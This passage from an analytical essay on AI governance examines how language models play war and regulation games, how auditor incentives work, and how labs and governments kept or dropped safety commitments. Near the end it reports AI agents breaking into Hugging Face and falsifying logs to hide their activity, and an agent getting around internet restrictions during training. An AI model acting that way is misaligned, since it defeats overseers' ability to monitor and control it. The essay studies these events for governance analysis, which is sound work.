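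The messages seem to have reduced war from 65 to 43 percent of games, but their content can explain little of the difference. As Chupilkin describes the rules, players see one another's messages only in later periods. Of the 34 wars in games with messages, 33 began in the first period, before anyone could read a message. In the basic game, 51 of 52 wars began then. After a peaceful first period, war was rare with or without messages, breaking out in 1 of 47 games with them and 1 of 29 without.

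The change in the first period was that players knew they would be able to talk. A player that expects a conversation may see more value in keeping the game going, or the mention of messages may itself make a model more cooperative. Showing players the messages before their first choice would test whether the content of the messages matters. The experiment does not test Baliga and Sjöström's account of how free messages can prevent an arms race.

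Public messages were sometimes no more peaceful than private explanations. About 49 percent of GPT-5's messages argued for attacking or striking first, and another 29 percent proposed rules, such as announcing an attack one period in advance. In 27 of the 34 wars only one player attacked, but Chupilkin does not report how many of those attackers had promised peace, so readers cannot measure how often the players lied.

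In the prompt, the action comes first, then the message and then the private explanation, so a model that answers in this order explains its choice after making it. Chupilkin warns against treating the explanations as a view into the model's mind. They are better evidence of which arguments the model produces for an action than of what caused the action.

Counting explanations can also mislead, because peaceful games produce more of them. A war in the first period leaves only 2 explanations, while ten peaceful periods leave 20. In the basic game, players favored continuing to cooperate in 51 percent of explanations and favored caution or striking first in 28 percent. But peaceful games supplied about 84 percent of the explanations while making up only 35 percent of the games, so these percentages make the players look more trusting than their actions do. Counting only the first explanation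 from each player would avoid this.

### Testing rules and predicting institutions

Model players are most useful for testing whether a rule makes a difference. They can play hundreds of games with only that rule changed, which groups of officials rarely have time for. For example, several models could play Intelligence Rising with and without a shared victory. If allowing a shared victory made treaties last longer for every model, under several wordings and after checks that the models understood the rules, it would be worth testing with people. If it did so for only one model, the result would be better evidence about that model than about the rule.

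Predicting how much real labs or governments would cooperate is much harder. Chupilkin cautions against reading his results as direct evidence of how states behave. A short description cannot turn a model into an institution whose safety researchers, investors and lawyers want different things. A lab that loses a race may also lose customers and staff, while a model loses nothing when its score falls.

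Comparing models with people solves only part of this problem. The people in the race experiment were anonymous, played for a short time and could not endanger anyone but themselves. Even if a model matched them perfectly, we would not know how it compared with a lab director who answers to a board, or a minister who expects the treaty to outlast the government. People who have worked in these institutions are better players for studying such roles, though they can play far fewer games.

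The evidence is more direct if a lab or government actually uses language models to negotiate or advise, because the model is then the real participant rather than a stand-in. The results would still apply only to the model and instructions tested, so anyone planning to use a newer model, or to give it a different role, would need to run the test again.

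## Regulators and auditors with interests of their own

In most of the games described so far, the enforcer is neutral. In the example of the two labs, inspectors search for a secret training run and report it if they find it, regardless of the consequences for themselves. Real inspectors have budgets to protect, and some hope for more work from the company they inspect. Their stated aim is safety, but their private payoff may be higher if they skip an inspection or report that all is well. The role-play games offer little evidence about this, because the teams rarely made audits a priority.

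### A regulator that gains nothing by checking

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models a game in which the regulator has payoffs of its own. A user chooses whether to trust an AI system enough to adopt it, a developer chooses whether to comply with safety rules, and a regulator chooses whether to check the developer and punish violations. The regulator may be a government agency or a private audit firm acting for the government. Delegating to a firm can save the government money, but the firm has its own profits to consider.

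In the main example, a user who adopts safe AI gains 4. The developer earns 4 from each adoption, and complying with the rules costs it 0.5. The regulator also receives 4 when a user adopts, since its funding depends on how widely people use AI. Checking costs the regulator 0.5. If it finds a violation, punishment costs the developer 1.5 and the regulator another 0.5. Unsafe AI gives the user a fraction ε of the benefit of safe AI, which can be negative. If ε is −0.1, a user who adopts unsafe AI loses 0.4.

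| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff from adopting | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Checks | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Complies | Does not check | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Violates | Checks | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Violates | Does not check | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user does not adopt, nobody earns anything, and a developer that complied or a regulator that checked has wasted 0.5.

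Regulators do better by not checking, whatever the others do. They save 0.5 if the developer complies and 1 if the developer violates the rules. Once regulators stop checking, developers save 0.5 by violating the rules, and users stop adopting because they would otherwise lose 0.4. All three parties end up with 0, although they could have had 4, 3.5 and 3.5.

A heavier fine does not solve this problem. If users trust the system, a developer complies as long as the chance of a check is above one in three. Raising the fine from 1.5 to 15 would lower that threshold to one in thirty, but the regulator would still have no reason to check even that often.

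In simulations by Alalawi and colleagues, users, developers and regulators each tend to copy others of their own kind who are doing better, so nobody needs to work all this out. Audit firms that cut corners make more money, so other firms start cutting corners too.

### What restores checking

One remedy is to reward regulators for the violations they catch. If the government pays 2 for each, catching a violator is worth 5 to the regulator instead of 3, while ignoring one is still worth 4. But checking a developer that complies still wastes 0.5, so checking is worthwhile only if more than a third of developers violate the rules. As regulators check more, developers start to comply, so regulators earn fewer rewards and stop checking. Violations then return, and the cycle repeats.

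According to the model's equations, if users keep adopting throughout, this cycle centres on a point where a third of developers violate and a third of regulators check. Tripling the fine would reduce the share of regulators that check to a ninth but leave violations at a third. Raising the reward from 2 to 5.5 would reduce violations to a tenth. The violation rate therefore depends on what the regulator gains from finding violations, while the fine mainly affects how much checking is needed. The reward also gives the regulator a reason to want some violations to continue. In the simulations where adopting AI could harm users (negative ε), the reward alone never led them to trust it.

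The other remedy is conditional trust, where users adopt an AI system only if its regulator has a good record. A regulator that skips a check then saves 0.5 but loses its funding of 4. If at least about one user in seven trusts conditionally and the rest never adopt, the regulator does better by checking, even without a reward for catching violators. Alalawi and colleagues found that when checks were cheap, conditional trust could lead to safe development and wide adoption, whether ε was positive or negative.

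It fails when checks are too expensive. If a check costs 5, the regulator loses 1 by checking even if every user trusts it. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible for the most advanced AI, because evaluators have to compete with developers for computing power and skilled staff. They suggest that governments subsidize organizations that make regulation more effective. In the example, a subsidy of 2 per check would make checking worthwhile again, but a grant paid whether or not the regulator checked would not.

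Conditional trust also requires users to know which regulators really check. For most people a check is a hidden action, since a careless audit can produce a report that looks like a careful one. Users also may not care whether regulators check. In the model, the person who adopts unsafe AI bears the harm, but a company that uses an AI system to write software may benefit from it even if the same system could help someone else build a weapon. That resembles the case where ε is positive. With ε at 0.2, a user gains 0.8 from unsafe AI and adopts it without considering the regulator. Conditional trust is therefore a more promising remedy for faulty products than for catastrophic risks, which fall mostly on people who never chose to use the product.

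A later paper, *Trust or Check?* (2026), supports the case for wary users. It models repeated dealings between users and developers, and defines trust as checking a partner's conduct less often. If users trust completely, companies can shift more and more risk onto them.

### How language models played the three parties

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large. In each game, one model played all three parties, which could not communicate. Games lasted either one round or ten.

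GPT-4o and Mistral Large reacted in opposite ways to conditional trust, which lets users take the regulator's record into account. In the single-round games without it, GPT-4o's users mostly refused to adopt, its developers were divided, and its regulators checked more often than the theory predicts. With conditional trust, all three became more cooperative. Mistral Large favored trust, compliance and checks without conditional trust, even when checks were expensive, but switched to no trust, no compliance and no checks with it.

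Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models may have absorbed public distrust of regulators from their training data, but leave this hypothesis for others to test. A simpler explanation for Mistral Large's switch, based on the payoffs, is that its players may have expected one another not to cooperate. With conditional trust and cheap checks, the game has two equilibria, one in which all three parties cooperate and one in which none does. A regulator that starts checking while nobody is adopting gains nothing and loses 0.5.

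The diligence of GPT-4o's regulators is harder to explain by payoffs, at least when the reward for catching violators was small. The prompts called the players "regulator", "developer" and "user", and a model may associate "regulator" with checking. As in the environmental game, researchers would have to vary the role and the payoffs separately to settle this.

Playing ten rounds changed the results again. The developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative but became less so, while the users it played showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues also gave one player at a time a personality, such as a strict or lenient regulator, in single-round games with conditional trust and checks that reduced the regulator's payoff only slightly. With few exceptions, both models chose no trust, no compliance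 and no checks, although GPT-4o had been cooperative in the same game without personalities.

These results are weak evidence on whether conditional trust would make real regulators more diligent, since two models given the same payoffs gave different results. They are a better argument against letting such models design or run a system of regulation, and Buscemi and colleagues also warn against this. Both models are now old, and newer ones might play differently.

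### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The regulator in the model does not have to please the developer, but pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had to please the industrial plants they inspected, because the plants chose and paid them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year field experiment that tested a different arrangement.

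Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the government's limit for particulate matter, a harmful form of air pollution. According to Duflo and colleagues, 59 percent actually did, so the auditors missed almost nine in ten violators. Careless measurement alone cannot explain this, because careless auditors would also have reported some compliant plants as over the limit. The auditors' readings instead tended to fall just below the limit.

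The experiment changed how auditors were assigned to plants, how they were paid and how others checked their work. An example shows why all three might matter. Suppose an auditor charges 10 for an audit and spends 2 of that on measuring the plant's emissions. It has a 90 percent chance of getting next year's contract if it reports that the plant complies, but only a 20 percent chance if it reports a violation. Reporting a violation therefore lowers its expected fees by 7. If it instead invents a reading just below the limit, it avoids that loss and saves the 2 it would have spent on measuring, so it is 9 better off than if it had measured and reported honestly.

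If someone rechecks one plant in ten and always detects a false reading, the penalty for lying must be above 90 to make honesty the more profitable choice. If an outside body assigns the auditors and ignores their past findings, the auditor no longer risks losing the 7, and any penalty above 20 is enough. Some checking is still necessary because the auditor can save 2 by not measuring at all, much like the regulator in the three-party model. A plant that pays its auditor directly can also delay the fee after an unwelcome finding.

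Duflo and colleagues report that auditors became more truthful under the new arrangement and falsely reported a much smaller share of plants as compliant. Plants under this arrangement also reduced their emissions. This reduction matters most, because better reports would have been of little use if the plants had kept polluting as much. It suggests that the plants expected an honest report of a violation to have consequences.

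The experiment is stronger evidence than the games, because the auditors and plants had real money at stake and somebody could check whether the reports were true. But it tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the method of payment, for example, could not count on the same improvement.

### What carries over to AI audits

Auditors of any kind can be tempted to please their clients. The temptation may be even stronger in AI, where only a few companies develop the most advanced models. An auditor that specializes in frontier AI might lose a large part of its business if it lost one client.

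The practice of checking an auditor's work is much harder to apply to AI. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare them with a legal limit, but no comparable limit exists for the risk that a model will help someone carry out an attack. Two honest auditors may therefore examine the same model and disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate.

Suppose a second auditor contradicts an honest report 30 percent of the time and a false one 70 percent of the time. With one report in ten rechecked, lying raises the chance of a penalty by only 4 percentage points. To outweigh the 2 an auditor saves by not doing the work, the penalty would have to be above 50 instead of 20. An honest auditor would also lose, on average, at least 1.5 of each 10 fee to undeserved penalties. Good auditors might leave the market, or report whatever they expected the second auditor to report.

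AI developers can also influence an audit by limiting its scope. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an auditor that accepts a narrow assignment, runs the tests and issues a favorable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, although the assignment left out the main risks. Rechecking the results would reveal nothing wrong, because the auditor would not have lied. Desai also warns against letting a firm assess controls it helped design, and wants auditors to disclose their business relationships before they start.

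Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, and she calls for minimum qualifications and independent quality reviews. Such rules could improve audits but also send more business to established firms like hers. Her argument about scope does not depend on that interest, because anyone can compare what an audit covered with the risks that matter.

Some questions in an AI audit have clear answers. An auditor can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, ran them before releasing the model, and reported a serious incident on time. A second auditor could repeat a specified test on the same version of the model. The lesson of Gujarat applies most directly to these questions, while a judgment that a model is safe enough depends more on the auditor's competence and independence.

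### Who chooses the auditor in Illinois and California

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of the largest frontier AI developers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the state's law after months of negotiations that the industry strongly influenced.

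The Illinois requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer itself must hire the auditor each year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains the rules on conflicts of interest between developers and auditors. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but no payment may depend on the results of the audit.

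These rules prohibit the crudest forms of influence, such as a bonus for a favorable report or an auditor that owns shares in the developer. They do not clearly remove the incentive in the pollution example, where the auditor received the same fee of 10 whatever it reported but feared losing the next contract. An AI developer that can choose a new auditor every year can create the same fear without making payment depend on the report.

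The law's scope partly avoids the measurement problem. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Skadden describes a broader audit that covers the developer's obligations under the act and its internal controls. In either case, the auditor mostly checks whether the developer kept its own commitments. If a developer promises in its framework to test before each release whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that the tests took place. But a developer that promises less can pass more easily, and even an honest auditor may have to give a clean report to a company with a weak framework.

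The developer must also publish a "high-level summary" of the audit report within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Publication could encourage something like conditional trust, as customers and investors learn which auditors find problems. The summary would have to describe what the auditor tested, left out and found. If the developer reports only that it complied, readers cannot tell a careful auditor from a lenient one.

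California has focused on the auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. CIO Dive reports that he also signed SB 813, which sets out how outside organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

According to a digest of AB 1405 that CalMatters published before the signing, a registered auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. The auditor also may not do the audit if it has a financial, business or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. An earlier draft also barred the auditor from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. That draft explicitly allowed the auditor to receive a fee from the company.

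The ban on job offers addresses an incentive that the fee example leaves out, a future salary that could be worth far more than another contract. But if the ban ends with the audit, an auditor can still be lenient in the hope of an offer a month later. A registry narrows the choice of auditor but still leaves it to the company, which could search a list of 20 firms for the one most likely to give it a favorable audit.

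### The auditor clause of the White House accord

The White House accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, is much less specific. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the auditor's reports.

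Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord does not name any auditors or impose penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Desai's main criticism is that the accord also fails to define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore hire a firm to audit controls that the firm helped design and still claim to have kept its commitment.

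After a meeting on December 3, 2026, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to each hire an external auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees are to aim for a first meeting by January 31, 2027. Each company will therefore hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. Reporting to an independent committee may protect an auditor from the managers whose work it criticizes, but the committee is still part of the company that pays for the audit.

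The companies could reduce this conflict without waiting for a law, for example by hiring an auditor for a fixed term of several years, with no renewal and no right to dismiss it for an unwelcome finding. The auditor would then have no future contract with that company to protect. It might still worry about its reputation with other developers, since there are few of them and they may prefer a lenient auditor.

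Having an outside body assign auditors would address both concerns. Illinois could still make developers pay for their audits, but collect the fees in a common fund and have a state office assign the auditors. But the office would have its own interests, and a state eager to keep its AI companies might assign them lenient auditors. Drawing auditors at random from a registry like California's would leave less room for favoritism, if enough of the registered firms were competent to audit a frontier developer.

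## What labs and states promised and what they did

After a game of Intelligence Rising, the players can tell one another their private goals. Companies and governments seldom reveal theirs, so outsiders have to judge them by what they promised, what they did and how they explained it. An actor may depart from a promise for several reasons, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
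|---|---|
| Concealed motive | Private records from the time of the promise that contradict it |
| Competitive pressure | Conduct that changes when rivals change theirs |
| Changed beliefs | New information that reached the actor before it changed course |
| Openly competing goals | Statements from the time of the promise that already declared both goals |

More than one reason can apply at once.

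### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangers, protecting the models' weights from theft and reporting publicly on what the models could do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. On the security of model weights, for example, they asked whether a company had cybersecurity practices for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees had access. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers scored every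 company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
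| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing for dangers | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The paper's abstract gives 17 percent for the security of model weights. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which has full marks in the results table but zero in the text. The 92 percent for marking content is also partly inflated, because companies that made no audio or images automatically received four points out of 30, as many as Apple earned in total.

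Some of the pattern fits the companies' private interests. All 16 described what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only Google and Inflection published evidence that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and such teams can hinder a product. But self-interest does not explain why eight companies scored zero on the commitment to reward people for reporting flaws, since a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them.

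A company could have kept its promises and still scored low, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. If half of them protected their weights properly but only a third of those published the evidence, the average score would be 17 percent. Some secrecy is also reasonable, since a detailed account of a company's security could help a thief. But at least one company had published evidence on each of the three security questions, so the others could probably have published something too.

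A high score also doesn't prove that the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's practices may already have fitted the commitments better. A promise to continue an existing practice requires no change, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if safety became expensive.

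Companies could also disagree in good faith about what they had promised. Meta said it had shared information by publishing material on its models' abilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence and require regular public reports.

An inspector could resolve some of this uncertainty by checking whether a company with a score of zero had a working program against insider threats. If it did, it had kept its promise in private. If it didn't, its budgets and internal messages might show whether it had planned a program and dropped it to save money for the race, or had never intended to have one.

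### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more demanding promise in September 2023. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. The company promised to pause if it became able to build more capable models before it could take the precautions they required, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. The policy allowed for loosening the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing toward an imminent global catastrophe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to a British government initiative, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy.

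The exception soon widened. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the policy's second version allowed Anthropic to lower its precautions if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent precautions. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

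Anthropic dropped the promise on February 24, 2026. It kept its existing precautions but presented many of the stricter ones as recommendations for the whole industry, and would not commit to following those alone.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and said that a single company might be unable to take the precautions needed at higher levels. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

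Its main argument was that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that this had not yet happened but calls it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as long as necessary to contain the risk, unless it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

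In this, Anthropic resembles the conditional cooperators in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, who gave more when others gave more. But the second condition is hard to meet because a single party can undo it, as with the treaties in the role-play games. And if every lab adopted the same rule, they might all wait for the others to go first. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race where even one rival cannot show that its models are safe. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close race is most dangerous when the teams know each other's capability.

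The old promise was meant to make Anthropic safer, but it also gave the company a private reason to understate danger. Williams and Freund, who work at the research organization GovAI, report Anthropic's concern that it had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have required very costly precautions or even a pause. Anthropic says it introduced stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model required them, which is some evidence that it resisted this incentive. However, it also says that these safeguards had a reasonable cost, so they are weak evidence of what it would have done if the promise had required a long pause.

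Many critics did not accept the explanation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider labs' safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund also think the company let people believe the promise was more binding than it was. They worry that other labs will weaken their promises without matching what Anthropic offered in return, such as public goals for safety work and regular reports on its models' risks. Anthropic largely grades itself on both. Williams and Freund still came to see the change more favorably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred honesty to a promise it would not keep.

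Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on the terms of its first policy, which allowed changes if the board approved them and the company published them before they took effect. But a promise does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it before it becomes hard to keep. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 8.

Investigating the promise about finances is a good way to learn about the company's motives. Its budgets and investor agreements from 2023 to 2025 would indicate whether it ever prepared to survive a pause. If it didn't, it may never have taken the promise seriously. If it prepared but stopped when rivals caught up, competition is the better explanation. Test results that worried its researchers before the decision would support its claim that it had learned how ambiguous the thresholds were.

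Anthropic's future conduct could also test its explanation. If all its competitors proved that their models were safe and Anthropic still refused to delay, it could no longer blame them. For now, the public evidence is largely Anthropic's own explanation, which could come from a sincere company under pressure or from one that had never meant to pause. Anthropic was at least open about its ambition to build powerful models, since its first policy stated that the goal was to make them safe to use, not to prohibit them.

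### Pauses after accidents

Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work in 2026 after AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. In one case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

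In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic announced it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

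These pauses show that a lab can stop some work without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence of its motives, because an accident also exposes a company to lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, so a lab that cared only about profit might pause for a few weeks too. Internal records of when and why each company restarted would be more informative. A lab that waited until its new safeguards had passed a test was probably more concerned about safety than one that restarted because a rival had released a better model.

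Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slower pace across the industry in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. This is consistent with the company's reason for dropping its promise, since he was asking everyone to slow down. But a slowdown can also protect the leader's position. The two motives would be easier to tell apart if Anthropic supported the same limits when it was behind.

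In 2023, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for global regulation, TIME published documents showing that the company had lobbied the European Union the year before. OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not be treated as "high risk" in themselves, a label that would have brought stricter requirements. The company told TIME that it had commented on the draft law at policymakers' request. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

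A company can sincerely want regulation and still object to a particular rule. To judge whether this was true of OpenAI, one would compare its private requests with its public positions. If its private amendments would have removed every requirement that burdened it, its public support would be weak evidence that it wanted regulation. If they replaced one demanding rule with another, the disagreement might have been about how to regulate. It would also matter whether the national rules it wanted in 2026 would replace stricter state laws.

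### Three governments against binding rules

In November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Technology. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that they wanted no sanctions at first.

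A code without sanctions would not restrain a company like the predatory lab in the earlier example, but it could help companies that already wanted to be careful learn what others expected.

The governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI and not in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports that they also did not want to introduce "untested norms". Both arguments have some merit. The same language model can be harmless in a travel app and dangerous in a hospital, and regulators had little experience with such models. But the first argument works less well for dangers that come with the model itself. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the company that trained it is much better placed to deal with this than the developer of a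 travel app.

The governments also had developers of foundation models to protect, including Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes the governments' position to pressure from domestic AI companies. It calls the position a U-turn that could jeopardize the entire act, because negotiators had already made progress on stricter rules for more powerful models.

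This timing suggests that lobbying mattered, but it does not prove that the stated reasons were false. A company can persuade a minister with a good argument as well as with a threat to move jobs abroad. Minutes of the meetings and earlier drafts of the joint paper might show which happened. The stated reasons would be more credible if officials had argued that regulation should cover only applications before the companies approached them. One could also compare EU members that had a foundation-model company with similar members that had none. If only those with a company objected, national interest would be the more likely explanation.

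Governments often say openly that they want successful technology companies, so this interest was not necessarily hidden. A minister may believe that Europe needs both safe AI and its own AI companies. France or Germany would receive most of the jobs and tax revenue from its AI companies, while the rest of Europe would bear much of the risk from their models. A government could therefore prefer weaker rules than Europe as a whole would choose, without lying.

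The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The European Commission proposed a compromise that kept stricter requirements for more powerful models but weakened the rules overall. The EU eventually adopted binding rules, which the European AI Office and national authorities now oversee and can enforce with penalties, according to BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation*. Companies now also have a code of practice that spells out their legal duties in more detail, whereas the original proposal would have used codes instead of such duties.

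### The White House accord and the race

The US government took a more openly divided position in September 2026. President Trump signed the White House accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised outside audits, internal controls on dangerous capabilities, and a team to check those controls. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", although nobody can enforce it in court.

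Trump continued to support rapid AI development and did not promise to slow it down. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the force is meant to keep America leading the world in AI, and it has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

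The administration's stated aims can explain this combination without a hidden motive. It said it wanted both safety and leadership, and it believed the companies could provide safety without giving up leadership. Crowell & Moring notes that in June the president had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, and says the accord appears to move in the other direction. But both the system and the accord are voluntary, so the change may be smaller than it seems.

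It is unclear from the declared goals which one the government would put first if they conflicted. Suppose an auditor concludes that the leading American model is unsafe just as a Chinese company is about to catch up. If the government asked the American developer to delay release, it would be giving up some of its lead for safety. If it pressed for an immediate release, leadership would evidently matter more to it. Until something like this happens, the accord is compatible with either priority. The Super Intelligence Force's report, due in early February 2027, could provide earlier evidence if it recommends any precaution that would slow American companies down.

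The companies' motives are also uncertain, since a voluntary agreement might prevent a stricter law. In the text quoted by The Western Journal, the signatories said they were committed to the measures whether or not anyone required them, and that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. One test of their motives would be whether they support such a law. A company that already takes every measure in the accord would lose little if everyone had to do the same, and would gain some protection from less careful rivals. It would need a good reason to oppose the law, such as badly designed enforcement.

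The accord repeats some of the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. Companies must ensure that their controls work "as intended", but the text sets no standard for what the controls should achieve. The quoted text also doesn't require companies to publish their auditors' reports. Future researchers could therefore check fairly easily whether each company had hired an auditor, but they might have no more evidence than Wang and colleagues had about whether its models were secure.

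Several executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had signed in 2023. They may have stopped caring about the commitments, objected to the wording, or not been invited to sign. Drafts of the accord and a list of the companies asked to join it would help show which explanation is right.

### A warning channel between rivals

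The United States and China agreed in late September to hold talks on advanced AI and to create a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. The White House said the talks would take place by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes a speech, reported on November 11, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they were still establishing the warning channel.

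Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow down. Trump made clear he did not want to share America's technological lead, and experts told VOA they did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He thinks America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

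A warning channel can still work between rivals, because neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, both governments would benefit from a quick explanation. They might therefore agree to the channel purely out of self-interest, so their agreement would not show whether either would accept limits on its own AI development.

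The same self-interest affects which accidents governments would report. Suppose a government loses 2 points by sending a report, because it reveals something about a secret project, and would lose 10 points if a rival retaliated by mistake. If a report would prevent any such mistake, the government gains by sending one only if the chance of retaliation is above 20 percent. It would report the hospital accident if it put that chance at 40 percent, but it would keep quiet about an accident inside a laboratory if the chance was only 5 percent, even though its rival might have learned something useful from the warning.

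Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before using the channel, both governments would have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. A government that did this would be making a more credible commitment than one that only attended the talks. If it failed to report an accident, the domestic records would also help show whether the company had hidden the accident from the government, officials had judged it too minor, or officials had known it was serious and decided not to tell their rival.
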